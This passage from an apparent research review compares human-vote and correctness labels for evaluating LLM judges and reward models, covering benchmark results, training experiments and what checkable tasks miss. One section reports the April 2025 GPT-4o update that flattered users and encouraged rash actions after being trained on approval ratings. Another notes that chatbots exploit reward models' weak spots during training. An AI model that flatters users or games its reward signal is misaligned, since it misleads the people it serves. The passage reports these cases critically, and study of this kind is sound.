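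To make judges use their existing knowledge, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before giving a verdict. Half of the reward was for a good solution and half for the right verdict. The model's accuracy on PPE's correctness half rose from 56.7% to 65.5%, and its agreement with human votes rose from 60.4% to 64.3%.

### Training labels and similar answers

Judges also learn from their training labels, so they can learn to favour style if the labels reward it. Tan and colleagues found that five leading reward models all scored between 59% and 64% on JudgeBench despite large differences in size, and attribute this to similar training data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers tried to improve the data. Their annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before deciding which answer was better. Language models then labelled a much larger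 collection, using the human labels as examples, and the final training set had 26 million pairs. The resulting model with 8 billion parameters scored 75.1% on PPE's correctness half, up from 62.5% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size, and 70.6% on votes, up from 62.2%. Some of the gain probably comes from a newer underlying model, Qwen3 instead of Llama 3.1. Still, both scores rose, so improving the labels need not raise one score at the expense of the other.

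Other training does seem to improve correctness at the expense of agreement with votes. Sun and colleagues report results for a version of RM-R1 that was built on a small reasoning model and trained to reason before giving its verdict. The underlying model agreed with 59.8% of votes and picked the correct answer 61.0% of the time. After training, it agreed with 53.5% of votes and picked the correct answer 64.7% of the time. CompassJudger-2, a judge of similar size, agreed with 64.8% of votes and picked the correct answer 58.0% of the time. Sun and colleagues used at most 512 pairs from each subset, so a difference of a few points on votes could be chance, but the 11-point gap between these two judges is too large for that.

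Answers from a single model are also harder to tell apart. Feng and colleagues gave judges 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different strength, and in the hard version all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were far less consistent on the hard version, where even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. Graduate-level researchers also found the hard version more difficult, taking 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3.

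A judge that wavers between two answers by the same model is inconsistent but not necessarily wrong, because the answers may be equally good. Answers that look similar also aren't always harder to judge. On the Arena pairs that Frick and colleagues class as similar, GPT-4o agreed with 67.2% of votes, almost the same as its 67.7% overall. The kind of mistake in JudgeBench's answers probably makes them hard to judge more than their similarity does, since each wrong answer was plausible enough for a strong model to write.

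To test how much this depends on which model wrote the answers, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9% across the same two sets. A model is therefore likely to judge worst when a developer asks it to choose among its own answers.

### Have newer judges closed the gap?

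Scores on these sets have risen unevenly since 2024. The table gives the results that *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists for two older judges, a judge trained to reason, and the new 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| Judge or reward model | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
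| J1-Llama-70B | 66.3% | 72.9% | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 75.1% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

J1-Llama-70B, the judge trained to reason, agrees with human votes slightly less often than GPT-4o but does clearly better on PPE correctness and RM-Bench. The two are level on JudgeBench, where none of the four judges reaches the 80.9% that o3-mini scored with instructions alone.

More recent tables on these sets still leave out newer models. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from the end of September 2026, uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its commercial judges, and the same Skywork model gets its best result. The scores are also less exact than their decimals suggest. ArmoRM, a reward model that should give an answer the same score every time, gets 59.7% on JudgeBench in one of these papers and 53.2% in the other, presumably because the set-ups differed.

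So we can't tell from these sets whether GPT-5-class and later judges have closed the gap. They have probably narrowed it, because judging ability rises with solving ability, and today's models solve many questions that GPT-4o could not. But a high score on JudgeBench would now be weak evidence, because its questions have been public since 2024 and a judge may have memorized the answers. The wrong answers in its pairs also come from GPT-4o rather than a current model. Testing a current judge as hard as JudgeBench tested GPT-4o would require repeating the procedure with harder questions and a current model's answers.

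Results on newer, harder material suggest that strong judges still miss many defects. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tests models on Hard2Verify, where they must find defects in written reasoning. On a 100-point score that balances missed defects against false alarms, GPT-5.4 gets 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 gets 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 69.5, all at high reasoning effort. About 82% of the defects Opus reports are genuine, but it finds only 62.5% of those that exist, so its approval of an answer is much less reliable than its objections.

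The results are somewhat better for mathematical proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human marks on whether a proof should pass in 85.5% of 200 cases, with a margin of error of about five points. GPT-OSS-120B did no worse on that decision, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. Opus was better only at ranking proofs by quality, where its scores correlated with human scores at 0.715, compared with 0.62–0.68 for the cheaper judges. A developer who needs only a pass or a fail may therefore gain little from using Opus, even though it is probably better at mathematics.

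## Which label better predicts how a model trained on the judge turns out?

Developers often test a reward model because they plan to train a chatbot with it, so a validation set is useful to them only if reward models that score higher on it produce better chatbots. Checking this is expensive because it requires training a separate chatbot with each reward model and then evaluating them all. Frick and colleagues did this for nine of the reward models they had tested on PPE, the benchmark with one half based on votes and the other on correctness.

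### Nine reward models, nine chatbots

All nine chatbots started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and differed only in the reward model used to train them. The researchers took 7,000 prompts from Arena conversations and 1,000 from sets of exam and mathematics questions, and had Llama write 16 answers to each. They used each reward model's scores to build a separate training set. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank (the same rank for all nine reward models) became the rejected one. They then trained each chatbot on its set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

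For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the chatbots with each other and with unaltered Llama models, casting 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Agrees with votes | Picks the correct answer | Arena score of its chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
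| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The original model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no detectable improvement. The best chatbot scored 38 points higher than the original, so it would win about 55% of votes against it, assuming the usual Elo scale.

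Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on votes predicts a chatbot's Arena score better than accuracy on correctness does, but the difference is small. The correlations calculated from the table are 0.71 for votes and 0.60 for correctness. With only nine chatbots, the data are compatible with true correlations from about 0.1 to 0.9 for votes and from about −0.1 to 0.9 for correctness. Accuracy on the mathematics questions alone has a correlation of about 0.75, as high as that for votes.

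Each label predicts poorly in some cases. A developer who relied on human votes would have rejected OffsetBias, which produced the fourth-best chatbot, and might have chosen the Llama-based Skywork model, which produced no gain. A developer who relied on correctness would have preferred the larger InternLM2 model to the smaller one, although the chatbot trained with the smaller one scored 31 points higher.

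The researchers also recalculated the Arena scores, controlling for length and formatting. The correlations with accuracy on votes fell slightly, while those with correctness did not change. The best chatbot still led the original by 32 points, so length and formatting explain little of its advantage.

They got their highest correlation, 0.80, by using a reward model's agreement with voters in the prompt categories where it agreed least, instead of its average agreement. They attribute this to a chatbot's ability to exploit, during training, any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but they compared many measures on the same nine chatbots, and the highest of many correlations is likely to be an overestimate.

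Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Its pairs include correct and buggy code, harmful requests and general chat, with labels that people had checked by hand. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a correlation within such a narrow range is unreliable, so the result doesn't show that a high RewardBench score makes a reward model worse. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces the benchmark's successor, reports that scores on the two versions agreed less for outside models than for models its researchers had trained, and suggests that such tuning may be the reason.

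The most important limit on the PPE experiment is that it measured the outcome by human vote. Arena visitors supplied the preference labels, most of the training prompts and the final votes on the chatbots. It would have been surprising if accuracy on votes had failed to predict further votes from the same website. The experiment can't show which label predicts whether a chatbot gives correct answers, because visitors could have voted for a chatbot that sounded right but was wrong.

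### When the outcome is mostly correctness

*RewardBench 2* comes closer to testing the reverse case. Most of its labels concern something like correctness: whether an answer contains factual errors, solves a mathematics problem, follows a precise instruction or stays on topic. The researchers took questions from seven other tests, six of which consist mainly of checkable tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models picked one of the 16. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

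The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well than the results of selection. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave almost the same results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had been built from a different model than the one being trained. Mismatched training prompts worsened the results too. Other benchmarks also predicted selection well but training badly.

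Pairwise accuracy may predict training badly because it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes do no harm and a few even help. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, a vague but half-right answer 50% of the time and an excellent answer 5% of the time, and these deserve scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average score is 0.3. In the simplest case they analyse, training changes the weight of each answer at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the average:

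rate = probability × (score − average)

The rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the vague answer and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for the excellent one. Training with perfect scores therefore favours the vague answer at first, because the model writes it so often. If the reward model mistakenly gives the vague answer 0, the average score falls to 0.05, and the rates become −0.025 for the vague answer and 0.0475 for the excellent one. This mistake speeds up learning, although a validation set would count it as an error. Mistakes on answers that the model almost never writes have hardly any effect.

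The formula comes from a simplified setting with a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues also tested its implications on real language models. They weighted each mistake by how much it should harm training, and the resulting scores usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlations were sometimes still weak. A reward model's value depends partly on which answers the model in training tends to write, and a fixed set of labelled pairs can't capture that.

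A validation set's subject matter also has to resemble that of the tasks used to measure the outcome. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes another training experiment with 17 reward models and an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark built for the cultural tasks being measured, explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%.

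*R-Align* (2026) found that judges' accuracy on a preference data set correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the models they trained. A stricter score that also counted whether the judge's reasoning was sound correlated at 0.95. The judges' accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, so it had little chance of predicting performance. Still, it makes sense that a judge with sound reasons would give better guidance on new answers than one that picks the right answer for a bad reason.

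### Training for preference or for correctness

All these experiments measure how well a test predicts training. Another approach is to train one model for correctness and another for preference, and compare the two. But developers usually train for correctness on mathematics problems and for preference on ordinary chat, so the prompts differ as well as the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompts and the reward separately.

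Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without chat training, and used PPO with 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with an answer key, or from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had no access to the key.

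| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Academic questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Academic questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
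| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The model trained on chat prompts with the reward model solved only three fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems than the model trained on mathematics prompts with the verifier, though only about 4% of the chat prompts were mathematical. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model scored twice as high as the mathematics-trained one. The reward alone explains little of this gap, since replacing the verifier with the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points. It added 12.7 points on the academic questions, presumably because answers to those can differ in more than correctness.

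The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The verifier still did slightly better on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.3 after mathematics training and 11.7 after chat training.

These results don't show that correctness labels are unnecessary. The reward model had learned from Skywork's fact-checked preference labels, so it probably rewards correctness to some extent, as Yin and colleagues suggest. The mathematics gains also seem to come mostly from bringing out abilities that the untrained model already had, since the MATH500 score rose to 76.4 with just 1,000 chat prompts and by less than three more points with 5,000. A reliable check of the answer may matter much more when teaching a strong model to solve problems that it can't yet solve.

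The open-ended scores also come from AI judges. Qwen2-72B-Instruct compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers instead, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model still scored higher, and it also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after style control, so the result doesn't depend on one judge or on length alone. But both judges may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model, and the scores don't measure whether the preferred answers contained more factual errors.

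Developers can use both rewards. A model trained first with the verifier and then with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with chat training alone, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

### When approval was the wrong target

Training a model for approval can raise approval without improving the model, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Two episodes in April 2025 involved much larger models and the public.

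On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and says that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have contributed.

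Before the release, a small number of users tried the model, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. The approval signal had correctly predicted that users would approve. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy hearing that a rash plan is brilliant but regret following it a month later.

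The usual correctness labels might not have caught the problem either. OpenAI's pre-release tests covered mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a score of 1417 on Arena, a site that ranks models by human votes. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", the wordier variant that Findeis and colleagues compared with the public model. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena, which runs the site, said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the variant for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons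 and later ranked the public version below several older models.

Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the Arena in March 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the reported score, even if none was tuned to please voters. If 27 equally good variants each had a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the top score would be about ten points too high on average. The episode doesn't show that the experimental variant was less accurate than the public one.

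A developer who wants a model to win votes should therefore test the reward model on votes, and one who wants correct answers should test it on correctness, preferably on the same kind of task. The evidence for testing on correctness is good when the reward model is used to select answers, but much weaker when it is used for training. The advantage of testing on votes was measured on only nine chatbots and could be chance. None of these controlled experiments trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so we don't know how well either label predicts the results of training today's largest models. Neither label measures whether users are still glad of a model's advice a month later, which is where GPT-4o failed.

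## What do tests limited to checkable tasks leave out?

JudgeBench and the correctness half of PPE use tasks chosen because a program can label the answers, not because people often bring them to chatbots. They then keep only some of the questions, pairs and answers. Some of these filtering choices overstate how well a judge would do in ordinary use, and others understate it.

### How a request drops out of the test

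Most checkable questions come from exams and contests, because those already have answer keys. According to *J1* (2025), PPE takes its correctness questions from five collections: exam questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, competition problems from MATH, short Python programs from MBPP-Plus, and instructions from IFEval. A judge's score on these subjects could overstate or understate how well it judges answers to everyday requests. Developers train models heavily on mathematics and code, where an automatic check can supply the reward, so a judge may be better at these than at comparing two pieces of advice about a quarrel with a landlord. But contest problems are also much harder than most of what people ask, and a judge that fails on them may still notice that a recipe omits the oven temperature.

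Even within these subjects, a question usually needs to have one short answer. "What is my average speed?" has one, but if the student had asked why the slower leg counts for more, no answer key could list every acceptable explanation. Short answers probably raise a judge's score, because the judge can solve the problem itself and compare its result with the last line of each answer without reading the rest. This doesn't work for a ten-page report, where any paragraph may contain the error. Program tests and IFEval allow longer answers but check only part of them. For example, IFEval can confirm that a cover letter stays under 200 words, but not that it is well written.

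Researchers then remove questions that a model always or never solves, or nearly so. Removing the ones it always solves lowers a judge's score, and removing the ones it never solves raises it. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions several times each. It always solves 500 of them, sometimes solves 300 and never solves 200. A judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it is right. It judges correctly 99% of the time on the easy questions, 75% on the middle group and 40% on the hardest, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the model. The judge therefore scores 75% on a test built from the middle group, but 80% on all 1,000 questions. If the model always solved 200 questions and never solved 500, the judge would still score 75% on the test, but 62% overall.

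Whether a question counts as hopeless also depends on how many times the model tries it. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time, and the question will drop out. With 32 attempts, this happens only 19% of the time, so a researcher who runs more attempts keeps more of the hard questions.

These tests also leave out pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, because a correctness label can't be used to choose between them. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, two of its answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 50%, so the tests leave out at least half of the pairs the model would naturally produce for any single question. At p = 0.9, 18% of pairs differ in correctness, 81% have two right answers and 1% have two wrong ones.

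The test leaves out pairs with two right answers, so it doesn't measure whether a judge can tell which correct answer is better. Cycling answers B and C both give 24 km/h, so a judge that prefers the bare number to the explanation isn't penalized. This matters in training, because when all of a model's attempts at a question are right, the judge's preferences alone determine which one the model learns to imitate. It also leaves out pairs with two wrong answers, where the judge should reject both. Without those pairs, the judge only has to pick the less suspicious answer, which is easier than deciding whether to approve a single answer, so this exclusion probably makes the judge look more reliable than it is.

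Finally, a judge's score depends on which models wrote the answers. *J1* describes PPE's correctness half as 12,700 pairs written by four models, but both answers in a pair come from the same model, as in JudgeBench. Their similar style keeps wrong answers from looking better than right ones, which may raise the judge's score, while a capable model's plausible errors lower it. When a developer compares a new chatbot with last year's, the answers differ more in style and the models differ more in ability. The tests' age also raises scores, because a current judge is looking for the mistakes of 2024 models.

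Because so many influences push a test's score in opposite directions, the test's design can't show whether the score is too high or too low for a particular use. But readers can see from the design which kinds of request the score is based on, and published studies of chatbot use show how common those requests are.

### What people ask chatbots to do

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. Between May 2024 and June 2025, computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%. But mathematics and programming make up 28% of JudgeBench, and the rest is exam questions and logic puzzles.

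By mid-2025, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of ChatGPT use, and information-seeking and writing for about 24% each. Tutoring and teaching, which the study counts as practical guidance, made up 10% of messages over the whole period. These messages are probably the closest match to exam questions, though a student who wants to understand a topic needs more than the answer. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied. A program could check whether an edited email kept the right names and dates, but not whether it sounds less annoyed than the original.

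The study covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out businesses and developers who use the models through other software. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT use in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to dedicated coding tools. If so, the low figure partly reflects a change of tools rather than how often people use AI to write code.

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) linked 35% of conversations on Claude's website to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) instead sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations, advice and other conversational answers made up about a third, written documents another third, and code and other technical work only about a sixth. The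 June sample includes ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not the coding tool Claude Code.

Most of the drop from 35% to a sixth probably comes from the change in what Anthropic counted. Someone who asks how a database index works is doing a programmer's task but gets an explanation rather than code. Coding had also been moving from the website to Claude Code. A judge that will mostly assess code for professional programmers therefore needs a different test from a judge that will assess everyday chat.

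The subject of a request is only a rough guide to whether a program can check the answer. Chatterji and colleagues classify a request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times as seeking information, and a request for a personal workout plan as practical guidance. A program can check the times against an answer key, but not the plan. Similarly, a sorting function is easy to test, while a request for a website leaves the layout, the wording and most of the features open.

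In the June report, Anthropic measured something close to this distinction. A classifier rated how much each request left for Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Mathematics, translation and simple questions and answers got the lowest ratings, while apps, websites, games and presentations got the highest. Requests with high ratings also tended to use more computation. The requests that leave Claude the most to decide, and where a bad decision could waste the most work, are the hardest to turn into test questions with one right answer.

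None of these studies reports the share of requests that a program could check. For ChatGPT, adding technical help (5%) to information-seeking (24%) gives a crude estimate of about 30%. This includes requests about recipes and shopping, which often have no single right answer, and excludes tutoring questions, some of which do have one.

### How much could the missing tasks matter?

Let w be the share of real tasks that are checkable, a the judge's accuracy on those tasks and b its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is the weighted average:

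A = wa + (1 − w)b

A test limited to checkable tasks measures only a, the judge's accuracy on those tasks. If they make up 30% of all tasks (w = 0.3) and the judge gets 90% of them right (a = 0.9), they contribute 27 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The remaining 70% of tasks add 35 points if the judge guesses and gets half of them right, for a total of 62%, or 70 points if it gets them all right, for a total of 97%.

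The table shows the same calculation for other values of w, with accuracy on checkable tasks still at 90%.

| Share of tasks that are checkable | Overall accuracy if the judge guesses elsewhere | Overall accuracy if it is perfect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 99% |
| 30% | 62% | 97% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 82% | 92% |

The width of the range is (1 − w)/2, which doesn't depend on a. When w is 0.3, improving the judge from 90% to 100% on checkable tasks raises both limits by three points, but the range is still 35 points wide. Testing more checkable questions would make the estimate of a more precise, but only evidence about b can narrow the range.

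A judge with the wrong taste could do worse than guess on open-ended tasks, scoring below 50% as the length rule did on PPE's programming pairs. At b = 0.4, the total would be 55%. The upper limit of perfect accuracy on open-ended tasks makes sense only where one answer is better, and two workout plans may suit the same runner equally well.

Under this formula, a modest difference in accuracy on the other tasks can reverse a ranking of judges based on checkable tasks. Suppose judge X is ten points more accurate than judge Y on checkable tasks. With w = 0.3, this gives X a lead of three points overall. Y makes up those three points if it is about 4.3 points more accurate on the other 70% of tasks, since 0.7 × 4.3 is about 3. A developer who picks X for its checkable score is therefore assuming that Y's advantage on the other tasks, if it has one, is smaller than that.

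Differences of this size occur in the initial scores that *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports. Kimi-K3 gets 93.5% on JudgeBench and 59.0% on Arena-Expert, a set based on human votes, while Gemma-4-31B gets 88.3% and 66.4%. If these were the values of a and b, Gemma would lead overall by 73% to 69% with w = 0.3. Human votes are too noisy to establish that Gemma is the better judge, but Kimi would have ranked higher on JudgeBench alone.

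### Choices in mathematics and code

The formula treats mathematics and programming as fully checkable, but people who choose between two working programs or two valid proofs also care about qualities that tests don't measure. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such choices a program or a written list of criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, coding, law and fiction, and defined 42 prediction tasks.

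The labels come from decisions that people had already made for their own purposes. Some are verdicts by a gatekeeper, such as whether the maintainer of a software project merged a proposed change. Others are expert selections, such as prizes, or community votes, such as those on answers at Math.SE, a website for mathematics questions. The researchers built three kinds of model to predict these decisions:

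1. A model that sees only the results of programs run on the text. Some programs test whether code runs or formulas are correct, and others measure surface features such as length.
2. A model that also sees a language model's scores on written criteria, such as whether every step of an argument follows from the last.
3. A full model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, which learns from the texts and the decisions directly and can also use the scores.

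A language model proposed most of the programs and criteria after seeing examples of the texts and decisions, and the researchers kept searching until new ones added little.

They measured accuracy with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, on texts that they had held back from training. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly drawn chosen text above a randomly drawn unchosen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The gap is the part of the full model's advantage over guessing that the written criteria fail to reproduce:

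gap = (AUC of full model − AUC with criteria) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

| Decision to predict | Programs only | Programs and criteria | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: code change merged | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Stack Overflow: votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |
| Math.SE: answer accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 8% |
| Math.SE: votes on answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
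| Reddit: votes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |

Spangher and colleagues report gaps of 8–26% across the mathematics tasks and 8–28% across the coding tasks. Fiction and academic peer review have the largest average gaps, at 34–39%. Programs alone leave out much more, reproducing only 26% of the full model's advantage over guessing for merged code changes and 40% for votes on mathematics answers. A judge trained only on automatic checks could therefore miss much of why maintainers accept one patch over another.

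The gaps also affect which answer a model picks. When the full model and the criteria-based model chose different answers to the same Math.SE question, the asker had accepted the full model's choice 1.4 times as often as the other's. For academic papers, where the outcome was measured by citations, the ratio was 4.4.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because they are shares of what the full model can predict, which isn't much. An AUC of 0.644 for accepted mathematics answers is not far above guessing. None of the three models captured whatever else decides which answer gets accepted.

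The programs are also a poor substitute for an answer key. On Math.SE, those meant to test correctness had an AUC of at most 0.55 for predicting which answer the asker accepted. Askers may still care about correctness, since most of the answers may be correct and a program written by a language model can't reliably check whether an argument in prose is sound. Good tests written by hand might capture more, but Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they used none, nor any criteria written by experts for the study.

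The mathematics gaps are less certain than they appear in the table. An answer's position on the page and the number of competing answers also predict which one gets accepted, and the full model may have learned to recognise signs of these in the text. When the researchers removed the influence of 36 such features, the full model's AUC for accepted answers fell from 0.644 to 0.579, below the 0.632 for written criteria. They consider this result uninformative because the adjustment also removes the effect of real quality that correlates with those features. That is a fair point, but the size of the gap is still unresolved. In another comparison on the same task, the best set of criteria reached only 0.582, which would make the gap 43% instead of 8%.

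The 28% for merged code changes is provisional too, because the full model for that task wasn't trained with the standard recipe. The paper describes 42 tasks, but only 28 have the full model needed to calculate a gap.

Spangher and colleagues discuss the gaps in terms of tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't put into words, such as a mathematician's sense that a proof is elegant. They state that a gap doesn't prove tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, such as too few criteria or a model too weak to apply them, but this is an argument by elimination. The decisions can also be poor measures of preference. A maintainer may reject good code because the project has other priorities, and citation counts measure attention as well as merit.

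The study is still good evidence that people's choices in mathematics and coding involve more than automatic checks can measure. It is much weaker evidence for any exact figure, or for the claim that what the checks miss is impossible to put into words.

### Why test on checkable tasks at all?

Defenders of checkable tests can accept all of this and still argue that people may learn more about a judge from reliable labels on a narrow range of tasks than from doubtful labels on a wide range.

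Part of the advantage is statistical, because a small set with reliable labels can distinguish two judges as well as a much larger set with less reliable ones. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and that errors in the labels are independent of the judges' errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the judges will score 86% and 77% on average. If 30% are wrong, they will score 66% and 62%. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, each judge must be tested on about 150 pairs when 5% of the labels are wrong and about 1,150 when 30% are wrong, assuming the judges see separate sets of pairs.

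This matters less when labels are easy to collect, and a voting site can collect thousands. The more serious problem is that errors in broad labels often aren't random. If voters share a preference for long answers, more votes won't remove it. The Math.SE data have a similar fault, since the record of accepted answers partly reflects which answers were available and where they appeared. Answer keys have errors too, but researchers can rework a disputed problem and correct the key, whereas they can't ask an anonymous voter what she would have chosen if she had noticed a mistake.

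A developer can reject a judge for a low score on checkable tasks without having to resolve disagreements about taste. If a judge is right on only 60% of these tasks and they make up 30% of its work, its overall accuracy can't exceed 88%, even if it makes no mistakes elsewhere. A high score is less decisive, because the judge could still do badly on the remaining 70%.

The defence is weakest when people describe the result more broadly than the label allows. Tan and colleagues present JudgeBench as a reliable platform for assessing increasingly advanced judges, without limiting the claim to correctness. A judge that scores 90% on it can usually pick the right answer from two attempts at a hard exam question. A developer who wants it to choose between two workout plans needs further reason to think the skill carries over.

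## Does accuracy on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

A developer who picks a judge for its high score on checkable tasks, and then uses it to compare workout plans, is assuming that judges ranked by their accuracy on correctness labels would come in the same order on open-ended tasks. The scores don't have to match. If every judge scored 20 points lower on short stories than on physics questions, the ranking would still carry over.

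### What evidence would test it?

The obvious test is to score the same judges on both kinds of task and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of judges, d is the difference between a judge's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give a ρ of 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1.

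The correlation ρ is hard to interpret because the labels for open-ended tasks are human judgments. A low ρ may mean that the judges' ranking really is different on open-ended tasks, or that the labels are too noisy to rank the judges reliably. A high ρ can also mislead. People's votes partly reflect correctness, so a judge that is good at finding errors scores higher on both sets of tasks. And if the comparison includes very weak and very strong judges, the strong ones will probably score higher on both sets, which doesn't help a developer choose between two strong judges.

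A convincing test would therefore use judges of similar overall ability and pairs of equally correct answers to open-ended tasks. Several people would label each pair independently, because how often they agree shows how much agreement to expect from a judge. The published comparisons only partly meet these conditions.

### How far do the rankings agree?

*J1* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* report results on both halves of PPE (Arena votes and correctness). In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks of five benchmarks, including PPE, into preference and correctness. The correlations below are calculated from their tables.

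| Judges or reward models compared | Number | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| *J1*: all judges | 10 | 0.94 |
| *J1*: without the four smallest | 6 | 0.71 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*: older and new reward models | 14 | 0.86 |
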